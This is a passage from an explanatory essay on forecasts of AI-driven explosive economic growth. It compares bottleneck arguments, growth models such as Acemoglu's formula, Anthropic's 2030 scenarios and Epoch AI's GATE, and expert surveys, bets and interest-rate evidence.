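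People would feel scarcity earlier, since they also want land for farms and forests. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that AI can't create more land or natural resources. But using them more efficiently would postpone the limits, and even 16 years of 30% annual growth would make the economy 67 times as large.

The laws of physics allow still more growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computers on Earth could in principle run 10^17 AI workers, about ten million times the present human population. Output growing at 30% a year would take 61 years to increase ten-million-fold. They think it "very unlikely" that physical limits would block explosive growth this century, though such limits would certainly end it eventually.

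### Experiments and regulation

Scientific research can also have bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti mention a 2025 paper by Benjamin Jones that applies the argument about weak links to research. Suppose experiments that AI can't improve make up half the cost of research, and the elasticity of substitution between experiments and thinking is 0.5. Unlimited thinking would then only double the pace of research. If experiments were 10% of the cost, it could make research ten times as fast.

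Better thinking might also make experiments more productive. Researchers could choose more promising ones, run more of them at once or replace some with simulations. But some results take time to appear, so a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years would still take at least five years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* warns that ideas may also keep getting harder to find, even when AI does the research.

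Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "very unlikely" that the difficulty of research would block explosive growth, because cheap AI workers could produce such growth with existing technology. Slow experiments would therefore mainly delay it. Such experiments would be a more serious obstacle if AI workers remained expensive, since growth would then depend on new technology to make those workers cheaper.

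Governments could deliberately slow AI down by restricting the largest training runs, requiring human supervision in places such as hospitals and courts, or using copyright law to limit training data. Such rules might be sensible even if they reduced growth. Governments will probably be able to detect large training runs for some time, because the runs need so much computing power.

A rule based on computing power would have to become stricter every year. In image recognition, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has halved every 9 to 16 months. If it halved once a year for AI in general, a system that only a few companies could afford to train today would cost about a thousandth as much to train in ten years.

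The rules would also have to cover most of the world. Suppose a country with a tenth of world output allowed full automation and grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 3%. After seven years, it would account for more than half of the world economy, and world growth would exceed 30%. Other governments would have strong economic and military reasons to follow. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore compare AI regulation with nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

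They also point to Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, smugglers often got workers, machines and plans out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology from others, but weaker evidence about whether governments can restrict its use at home. A law that reserves a task for people can work within one country for decades.

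Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation would block explosive growth. A delay seems much more plausible, since preventing explosive growth for the rest of the century would require strict rules in nearly every large economy, with no lasting exceptions.

### Demand for human work

People might keep some tasks for themselves even if machines could do them better. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but audiences still prefer to watch people compete. Many people may also want a human teacher or therapist. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how far output could rise if some share of all tasks stayed with people, for several values of that share, and workers moved into those tasks from the rest of the economy.

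| Tasks that people keep | Largest rise in output, elasticity 0.33 | Largest rise in output, elasticity 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89-fold | 36,000-fold |
| 10% | 32-fold | 3,200-fold |
| 25% | 8-fold | 128-fold |

They think 5% to 10% is realistic, with an elasticity of about 0.7. If so, growth could run at 30% for decades before a preference for human work limited it, so they judge this preference "very unlikely" to block explosive growth. But both figures are guesses about how people would behave in an economy that nobody has seen. In the least favourable case, an eightfold rise, growth could reach 30% only if the whole rise took less than eight years.

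The same calculation applies when people keep tasks because they don't trust machines. Firms may need someone to check an AI system that invents facts, or may refuse to let it make important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "unlikely" that such problems would prevent explosive growth, but they say this outcome is quite plausible if a quarter of all tasks stay with people and the elasticity is about a third. Making AI more reliable would shrink that share, so poor reliability could end up only delaying explosive growth.

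### How statistics count goods that become nearly free

Rapid automation may raise measured GDP much less than it raises physical quantities. In the earlier example, the output of half of all tasks rose 16-fold in four years. Valued at the original prices, total output would be 8.5 times as large. Modern GDP statistics give less weight to goods as people spend a smaller share of their money on them, and by that method total output would be only 1.9 times as large.

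The lower figure is correct because, if the tasks complement each other, people don't benefit much from having 16 times as much of only half of them. The number of computer chips or lines of code could therefore explode while economists correctly report modest growth. AI could also greatly increase military power or energy use without world output ever growing by 30% a year.

Statistical agencies can also make errors, for example by adding new products late or leaving out free services. Such errors appear to have been small in the past. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised US growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014, and they judge it "unlikely" that measurement errors would hide growth of 30%. If errors did hide it, a forecast of measured GWP growth would be wrong, even though the economy would have changed just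 as much.

### Why the objections don't simply add up

Erdil and Besiroglu call each of nine objections "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to block explosive growth. Yet they think such growth this century is only about as likely as not, even if AI can do almost all human work. Several small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five "unlikely" objections had a 10% chance of blocking explosive growth, and each of the four "very unlikely" ones had a 3% chance. If the objections were independent, there would be a 52% chance that none of them did.

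These obstacles aren't independent. A low elasticity of substitution between tasks would make human preferences, unreliable AI and slow automation more serious obstacles. Very capable AI might find ways around several bottlenecks, and the huge profits from using it would make regulation harder to maintain. When risks tend to occur together, the chance that at least one occurs is lower than it would be if they were independent. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore consider any probability of explosive growth below 20% unreasonably low if AI can do most or all tasks.

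## What simulations of AI-driven growth project

How much bottlenecks slow growth depends on how much work AI takes over and how quickly. Several economists have assigned values to both and calculated how output would grow. Their results for the next few years range from almost no change to growth above 20% a year. Each result shows what would happen if its assumptions were right, and none comes with a probability.

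### A formula that multiplies shares

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published the best-known low estimate in 2024. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got an answer ten times as high. The formula is

rise in TFP = exposed tasks × share worth automating × cost saving × labour's share

"Exposed tasks" means the share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect. The calculation includes labour's share because the saving applies to labour costs. The inputs below come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

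| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply, so Acemoglu has firms using AI for less than 5% of the economy's work, while Aghion and Bunel have them using it for 30%. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that low estimates of AI's effect on GDP are based only on what recent models such as GPT-4 can do, not on future models.

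The formula can't produce accelerating growth, whatever the inputs, because it adds up one-off savings. When a firm cuts the cost of a task by 27%, productivity rises once and then stays at the new level. The formula doesn't let the extra output pay for more machines, research or further automation. If labour's share were 60%, TFP would rise by at most 60%, even if AI did every task for free. Spread over ten years, that is growth of 4.8% a year, with no further gains afterwards.

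The formula rests on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978, which says that a small fall in the cost of a task raises productivity by that fall multiplied by the task's share of spending. The formula works well for small changes, but large ones alter the spending shares. I think it is a sensible way to estimate what a limited technology adds in a decade. It can't be evidence against explosive growth, because it leaves out the feedback that would cause such growth.

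### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula but lets the inputs rise over time and lets investment respond. The AI developer Anthropic published the paper through its Anthropic Institute and has a commercial interest in how powerful people expect AI to be. Because the equations are public and anyone can rerun them, bias is more likely in the choice of scenarios than in the arithmetic.

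The model covers the United States up to 2030. Output depends on many tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as in the bottleneck example. People or machines can do each task, and AI affects only cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, which employs 62% of workers. Five inputs define a scenario:

- m, the share of all labour tasks that AI affects
- d, the share of that work for which people actually use AI
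- a, the productivity gain on that work, in logarithms
- q, the share of that work that AI does alone, as opposed to helping a worker
- v, the number of new human tasks that appear for each task AI takes over

The rise in TFP is then roughly 0.6 × m × d × a, where 0.6 is labour's share of income. This is close to Acemoglu's formula. The rise in output per worker is larger:

m·d·a + (1−v)·q·m·d − 0.5·q·m·d·a − 0.33·r

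The first term is the productivity gain. The second arises because a machine that takes over a task adds capital to the economy, while the worker remains available for other jobs. The third lowers the total because tasks complement each other, so demand for the automated work rises less than its cost falls. In the last term, r is the rise in the price of renting capital. The model assumes that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in that price.

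With the middle scenario's inputs, the four terms are 5.4%, 6.8%, −2.0% and −1.5%, which add up to about 8.6%. The new capital therefore matters at least as much as the productivity gain. Unemployment among displaced workers reduces the total slightly.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
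| Share of all work that involves AI (m × d) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share that AI does alone (q) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task (v) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

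The modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to the 2% a year that GDP would grow without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and GDP would double every four and a half years if growth stayed at its 2030 rate. That growth rate is only about half the threshold for explosive growth, and it is for a single country.

The high growth comes directly from how fast the inputs rise. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it for 10% of the work in those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. The extreme scenario raises AI's share of all work to 30% in three and a half years. The model limits AI to cognitive work, so that share could only about double again after 2030. They stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robots.

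Research adds little to growth in this model. AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research, so the research budget grows only as much as GDP does. Ideas also get harder to find, at a rate based on US estimates by Bloom and colleagues. In the extreme scenario, a research budget about a third larger than it would otherwise have been raises the growth of ideas from 1.67% to 2.02% a year, and the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher by 2030. New ideas also don't improve AI, so if AI speeds up AI research, the user has to account for that by choosing a higher value of *a*.

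Korinek and colleagues therefore say that the model can't produce a singularity and that its effects on innovation are probably a lower bound. Korinek also worked with Davidson on the model in which automating AI research leads to a singularity within six years. The two models' results differ so much because the models include different things, so the low research effect here isn't evidence against the other model.

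Two robustness checks show that the supply of capital matters a lot for growth. If the capital stock rises by only 1% for each 1% rise in its rental price, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher than without AI, instead of 32% higher, and the average wage is 9% lower. If investors supply unlimited capital at today's return, GDP is 43% higher and the average wage is 30% higher.

The other check varies how slowly wages in cognitive jobs adjust. This changes GDP much less, from 37% above the no-AI path with fully flexible wages to 29% above it with very rigid ones, but it has a large effect on workers. With flexible wages, pay in cognitive jobs falls 42% below its no-AI path and few people lose their jobs, while with rigid wages, pay holds up but 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

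Acemoglu, Moll and other outside economists commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse it. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some thought the extreme case was closer to a thought experiment than a scenario, while others thought the modest case understated what the data already show. More than one economist argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

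Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how much people will use it. When they put each person's answers into the model, median projected growth in 2030 was 5.3%, and the middle half of results ran from 3% to 10%. The median is close to the substantial scenario, but that doesn't make the scenario the most likely one. The respondents answered questions about AI and jobs, and the growth rates come from the model.

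### Models in which growth pays for more automation

In the Anthropic scenarios, the user decides how fast automation proceeds. Other models estimate its pace from the amount of computing power that people build. Tom Davidson published an influential compute-based model of AI "takeoff" in 2023. He assumed that training AI with more computing power lets it do more tasks, until it can do all of them. He used the term "FLOP gap", after a unit of computation, for the difference between the computing power at which AI starts to have a significant economic effect and the amount needed for full automation.

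Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 paper *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* links computing power to automation in a similar way. Anthropic cites it for scenarios in which output doubles but wages collapse. This can happen because once a machine can do every job, employers have no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs.

The research organisation Epoch AI built on this work in *GATE* (2025), which describes the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Ege Erdil, who wrote about explosive growth with Besiroglu, started the project. The model's three parts form a loop.

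The first part turns investment into computing power. People can spend money on chips, research into better chips, or research into more efficient software. Both kinds of research get harder as technology improves.

The second part uses Davidson's FLOP gap to estimate how much automation a given amount of computing power allows. If full automation needs 10^36 calculations and the gap is five powers of ten, automation begins at 10^31 calculations, and each tenfold increase lets AI do another fifth of the tasks. Computing power that isn't needed for training is used to run "digital workers".

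The third part calculates world output:

Y = A·T^0.65·K^0.35

This is the standard production function with T in place of labour. T combines all the tasks that people and digital workers do, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. General technology stays constant, so AI doesn't speed up research outside AI itself. Part of the output goes into more computing power, which raises output further. A single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise consumption over time.

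With GATE's default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, call this extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode on the model, were just as incredulous. Potlogea and Ho were more surprised by how little automation such growth required. Growth could exceed 20% a year when AI was capable of only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it was capable of somewhere between 50% and 70%.

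This is consistent with the remaining human tasks holding output back, as the equations show. If digital workers supply unlimited amounts of 30% of tasks and people move to the other 70%, T rises about 2.5-fold and output rises by 80%, even without more ordinary capital. That is growth of 22% a year if it happens over three years, but only 4% a year if it takes 15. GATE's growth rates are high mainly because the planner invests an enormous amount in automation, which makes it happen fast.

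The planner's ideal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and about 65 times what the five largest data-centre builders spent. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, although they admit that investors may see something the model leaves out. I think the second explanation is more likely to account for most of the gap, because the planner knows in advance that full automation is possible and doesn't have to worry about competitors, regulators or robots.

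Epoch AI added three optional frictions to make the model less extreme. In these, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors think there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and workers who lose their task never find another. With all three, the economy grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation. But even with the first two frictions, initial AI investment is about 15% of world output, so those two don't solve the investment puzzle.

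A commenter on the forum post *On Not Feeling the AGI* objected that GATE excludes by design the Baumol effects that growth economists consider most important. The model includes bottlenecks between labour tasks, but it has only one final product, so spending can't shift from goods that AI makes cheap to goods that stay expensive. It also lets software replace people in physical jobs without robots.

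The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, thought it effectively ignored AI that works faster or better than people, and he found it hard to tell what the paper added to Davidson's model. Another reviewer, Ben Golub, praised how it combines AI engineering with growth economics. Including general technological progress would also raise growth and, according to the paper, could make it hyperbolic, which the paper's method for finding the best investment path can't easily handle.

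Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* (2025) advises readers to treat the results as a description of how the feedback works, not as precise predictions. The model's documentation adds that the results aren't Epoch AI's own forecasts and that some combinations of settings produce errors.

### Why the projections differ so much

| Projection | Work that AI takes on | Elasticity between tasks | Does research speed up? | Result |
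|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 5% in ten years | Not in the formula | No | TFP growth up 0.07 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% in ten years | Not in the formula | No | TFP growth up 0.7 points a year |
| Modest scenario | 4% by 2030 | 0.5 | Barely | GDP growth of 2.4% |
| Substantial scenario | 12% by 2030 | 0.5 | Slightly | GDP growth of 5.4% |
| Extreme scenario | 30% by 2030 | 0.5 | Slightly | GDP growth of 15.4% |
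| GATE, default | 30% within a few years | 0.6 | Only for chips and AI software | World growth above 20% |
| GATE with frictions | 40%, more slowly | 0.6 | Only for chips and AI software | World growth of 12% |

In both Aghion and Bunel's estimate and the extreme scenario, AI takes on about 30% of work, but it adds 0.7 percentage points to annual growth in the first and 13.4 in the second. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each contributes to the gap.

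| Change | AI's addition to annual growth |
|---|---|
| Aghion and Bunel's estimate | 0.7 points |
| AI saves more on each task | 1.3 points |
| The gain takes six years instead of ten | 2.1 points |
| Extra capital counts too, so the measure is GDP instead of TFP | 4.7 points |
| Only the final year counts, when AI is spreading fastest | 13.4 points |

Much of the apparent disagreement therefore arises because the figures measure different things. A ten-year average of TFP growth will look small next to GDP growth in the fastest year of a rapid transition. The more substantial disagreement is about how fast the transition happens and how much new capital automation attracts.

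Acemoglu's estimate is lower than Aghion and Bunel's mainly because AI takes on much less work in it. The differences among the Anthropic scenarios come more evenly from three factors. From the modest to the extreme scenario, the share of tasks AI affects rises 2.5-fold, its use on those tasks threefold, and the gain from using it 2.7-fold, which together raise the effect on TFP about 20-fold. Korinek stresses adoption in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), pointing out that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

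The elasticity between tasks explains less of the spread than the debate about bottlenecks might suggest. In the extreme scenario, if workers could change jobs freely, setting it to 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, would reduce the gain in GDP only from about 43% to 42%. AI roughly doubles productivity on the work it takes on, which isn't enough to make the other tasks very scarce. In the GATE example with unlimited digital workers, the same change cuts the rise in output from 80% to 39%. The effect would be larger still if AI did 90% of tasks.

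Projected growth beyond the next decade depends most on whether extra output leads to further automation. It does in GATE, but not in Acemoglu's formula or the Anthropic scenarios, where growth slows again unless someone assumes larger gains. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar divide among experts, who disagree more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI will improve.

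New data should soon help to narrow down the Anthropic scenarios. The share of work that involves AI would have to grow from 1.4% in mid-2026 by an average of about 35% a year to match the modest scenario, 85% for the substantial one and 140% for the extreme one. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek expects it to become clear in the next year or two how fast AI is improving and spreading. GDP data will take longer to distinguish the scenarios, because GDP barely differs between them before 2028 and an unrelated shock could hide the early signs.

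## What economists, AI researchers and forecasters expect

Simulations show what growth would follow from certain assumptions, but people still have to judge how likely those assumptions are. Economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters have done so in surveys, public statements and bets. Most of their forecasts stop at 2030 or 2035, and very few reach 2100.

### Forecasts to 2100

Davidson's 2021 report cites a survey of experts on long-run growth. On average, they expected world income per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. Davidson points out that the questions didn't mention AI or extreme outcomes, so the experts may not have considered either.

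An average over many decades can also hide a late burst of growth. If income grew by 2% a year for 72 years and then by 30% a year for eight, average growth over the 80 years would be only 4.5%. An expert could therefore expect explosive growth near the end of the century and still be confident that the average would stay below 5%. The mean answer of 2.1% suggests that hardly any of them expected such a burst.

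Tamay Besiroglu described similar results in a talk, according to *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*. Growth economists including Angus Deaton, Charles Jones and Robert Gordon expected growth of about 2% a year over the coming century, and most gave a 90% range of 1% to 4%. Besiroglu contrasted this with Paul Christiano's estimate of a 40% chance that a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of the sun's energy, will exist by 2040.

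The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts, according to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). Participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median estimate was 5% among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts.

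The participants then read each other's arguments, and the organisers rewarded them for predicting the other group's answers. The superforecasters' median fell to 2.5%, while the AI experts' stayed at 25%. In a later project, 22 people who disagreed about AI's risk to humanity each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts didn't converge either.

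The tournament asked about 15% growth, half the threshold for explosive growth, so the same forecasters would presumably have given 30% growth a lower chance. They also stopped updating their answers in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Few other forecasts extend to 2100. One, by Erdil and Besiroglu, gives explosive growth a roughly even chance, assuming AI can do almost all human work.

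### Forecasts to 2030 and 2050

The best evidence about the next 25 years comes from the institute's survey of 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. Karger and colleagues ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

Economists, superforecasters and members of the public forecast US growth twice, first based on everything they believed and then assuming rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI performs it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%.

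| Group | Growth per year, 2025–2029 | Growth per year, 2045–2049 | Growth in 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid | Chance of growth above 10% in 2045–2049 | The same chance if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

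The growth figures are medians, and the chances combine the forecasts of everyone in a group. Both refer to growth averaged over five years, so growth in a single year could be faster.

The economists were slightly more optimistic than most official and private forecasters, eight of whom expected growth of about 2% up to 2029. But even the AI experts saw little chance of growth above 10% by mid-century.

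Surprisingly, economists expected only 3.5% growth about 15 to 20 years after AI had surpassed people at most tasks. In their written explanations, they most often mentioned the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that very capable AI could hold output down by causing unrest or putting many people out of work.

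Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives explosive growth only if an AI worker costs no more than about $15,000, or a few months of an average American's pay, so matching human costs wouldn't be enough. But the cost of computing has been falling quickly, and AI would presumably become much cheaper between 2030 and 2050. A forecast of 3.5% growth therefore implies that slow adoption or other bottlenecks would hold back the economy for most of that time.

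The survey's sample is a weakness. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 147 (about 3%) finished. One target group was Nobel laureates and other especially prominent economists, but only two of them are in the final sample. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and continent made little difference, but it can't correct for differences in interest in AI.

Members of each group also disagree widely, which the medians don't show. Bayesian Investor, who took part as a superforecaster and discusses the results in *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

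Other polls of economists are harder to interpret because respondents didn't give numbers. In a Financial Times poll of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States, published in October 2026, 54% expected AI to bring significant gains in growth and productivity to many or nearly all of the G20 economies over the next ten years (冷眸 (2026), in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*). The Kent Clark Center asked leading economists whether AI would lead to a "substantial increase" in income growth in the United States and Western Europe over ten years. An economist might call an extra half a percentage point a year significant or substantial, so a "yes" in either poll is compatible with growth far below 10%.

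### Why AI insiders and economists disagree

The gap looks much larger in public statements. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected published forecasts of how much AI would add to annual growth, mostly over the following decade. Economists at Goldman Sachs expected 1.5 percentage points, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected 2.8. According to Asterisk Magazine's summary of the collection, almost all economists expect less than 3 points, while AI insiders expect much more, in some cases as much as 30.

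Moll and Imas give examples of the insiders' claims. Dario Amodei has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but an economy that doubled twice in a decade would grow by only about 15% a year.

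These statements are a poor guide to what most people in AI expect. Amodei and Aschenbrenner were describing what could happen, whereas survey respondents give their best guess. The median AI expert in the 2026 survey expected growth of 2.5% until 2030. People with dramatic views may be more likely to publish them. But the survey had only 27 respondents from AI companies, so it could have missed the most optimistic part of the industry.

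Cunningham argues that the two sides mostly accept the same economic logic and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues conclude the opposite, because their respondents' forecasts differed widely even when everyone assumed the same AI progress. Moll and Imas, for example, believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, yet expect growth of only 4–5%.

But the survey's scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two people who accept the rapid scenario might still disagree about how much AI would improve by 2050. The analysis would count this as a disagreement about economics, so it probably overstates how much of the dispute over 2050 is economic.

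A survey by Anthropic supports Cunningham's side. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the company's staff with US adults:

| Answer | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% | over 50% |
| AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less | 26% | 59% |

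The second row covers US workers, and the third covers people who use AI at work. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore disagreed about what AI would be able to do but had similar views about the consequences. But this comparison is about unemployment rather than growth, and the general public's views can't be substituted for those of economists.

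In the Asterisk Magazine essay, a sceptic of explosive growth gives a different explanation for why debate changes so few minds. The sceptic thinks the arguments on both sides are weak, so people reasonably stay close to their initial beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence that has little to do with AI. For instance, Jones and Tonetti's model produces anything from ordinary growth to infinite income depending on its assumptions, so each side can find support for its view in it.

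On the tournament's figures, a superforecaster would need evidence 13 times as likely to appear if very fast growth was coming as if it wasn't to move from a 2.5% chance of such growth to 25%. No growth model provides evidence close to that strong. But weak arguments are also a reason to doubt one's own starting estimate, especially when well-informed people start from a different one. The weakness of the arguments helps explain why the disagreement persists, but it doesn't show that either side is right to be confident.

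Each group also has incentives and habits that could bias its views. Many employees of AI companies own shares that would gain value if investors expected AI to transform the economy, and people who expect this are more likely to join such companies. They also work mostly on software, where AI works unusually well. But some see new models before anyone else, so their optimism may partly reflect better information.

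Economists are trained on data in which frontier growth has stayed near 2% for 150 years, and they often choose models because those models reproduce steady growth. Wrongly predicting 30% growth would also hurt an economist's reputation more than wrongly predicting 2%, because many others would have made the second mistake too. Economists' knowledge of how slowly past technologies spread is relevant, but it could mislead them if AI can install and operate itself.

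Superforecasters have the best record of accuracy, but they earned it on questions that were resolved fairly soon. Basing a forecast on how often something has happened before works well for such questions but may work badly for an event with no precedent. Nobody can check superforecasters' predictions for 2100 in time to learn from them.

### Bets on fast growth

Bets give people a financial reason to be honest about their beliefs. The August 2026 bet between Benjamin Moll, William MacAskill and others consists of three separate bets at the same odds, according to the bettors' statement of terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

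MacAskill's side wins the bet if official US output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level in any quarter a year or more earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. Only humans count towards the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The stakes rise with consumer prices, and MacAskill would give any winnings to charity.

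These odds imply a 20% chance only if a dollar is worth the same to the bettors whichever side wins. In a world of explosive growth, the bettors would probably be much richer, so an extra dollar would matter less to them. If it mattered half as much, a $4 prize would be worth only as much to them as $2 would be without explosive growth, and the bet would be fair at a 33% chance. MacAskill's side may therefore need to believe the chance is well above 20%, while Moll's side could accept the bet even if it believed the chance was somewhat above 20%.

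An earlier bet partly avoids this problem by paying in shares, which would probably rise in value if growth exploded. As Bryan Caplan explains in *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett wins if either world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% before 2043. Ted Sanders would then owe him a stock-market fund holding bought for $4,000 in 2023. Otherwise, Barnett owes Sanders a quarter as much. Caplan has since made a similar bet with Barnett. All these bets involve a handful of people who sought each other out, so they show that informed people disagree but not what most informed people think.

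### What interest rates imply

Bond markets involve far more people and money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer them a better return. Rates would also be high if investors expected AI to kill everyone, because savings would be useless.

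A textbook rule shows the size of the effect:

real interest rate = ρ + γ × growth in consumption per person

where ρ measures impatience and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, certain growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and certain growth of 30% gives 31%. Real rates in the data that Chow and colleagues examined had never risen above 5%. The 30-year US rate was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year.

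Interest rates have since become mild evidence of transformation, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's July 2026 tracker. But rates can rise even if investors don't expect explosive growth. Klein (2026) notes in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that better returns on new investments might by themselves require a higher cost of capital. Heavy borrowing by governments, or to build data centres, could also raise rates.

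Low interest rates are also weaker evidence against explosive growth than the 31% figure suggests, because nobody is certain that it will happen. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a bond's owner becomes so rich before it matures that the repayment no longer matters. That chance lowers the bond's value today by at most 20%. For a 30-year bond, this raises the annual interest rate by only about 0.7 percentage points.

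| Chance of explosive growth before the bond matures | Largest rise in the 10-year rate | Largest rise in the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |

A 30-year rate of 1.6% is therefore hard to reconcile with an 80% chance, since without that chance the rate would have to be about −4%. A 10% or 20% chance fits easily, because its effect could be too small to distinguish from the other things that move interest rates.

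Investors could also be wrong. Someone who expected explosive growth in 15 years could bet on higher rates, but might lose money for years before other investors agreed. If people expected the gains to go mainly to the owners of AI companies, workers who feared for their jobs might save more, which would lower rates. Even if investors were perfectly informed, bond rates would reveal little about the later part of the century, because a 30-year bond issued today matures in 2056.

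## How the models are turned into a probability by 2100

Few forecasts reach 2100, so anyone who wants a probability of explosive growth by then has to construct one. The simplest method is to extend the historical curve of world output, which can make explosive growth look almost certain. The alternative is to multiply the chance that people will develop sufficiently capable AI by the chance that such AI would cause explosive growth. The best-known estimate made this way was about 30%.

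### Why the curve gives such a high probability

Neither Roodman's equation nor Davidson's growth-multiplier model includes AI. Roodman's gives a probability of explosive growth by 2100 close to 100%, and Davidson's gives one slightly above 50%. Both probabilities depend on the assumption that growth is still accelerating, and they reflect random variation around that acceleration.

The predicted dates also depend on combining data from before and after the industrial revolution. When Davidson fitted Roodman's equation only to data up to 1600, the median date for explosive growth moved from 2043 to 2951. Using only data since 1800 gave a median of 2213 and a B of 0.03, which is barely distinguishable from exponential growth. The growth-multiplier model gave medians of 2166 and 2302, but still a 10% chance of explosive growth by about 2060. Growth rose within each period, but much of the predicted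 explosion comes from the increase in growth between them.

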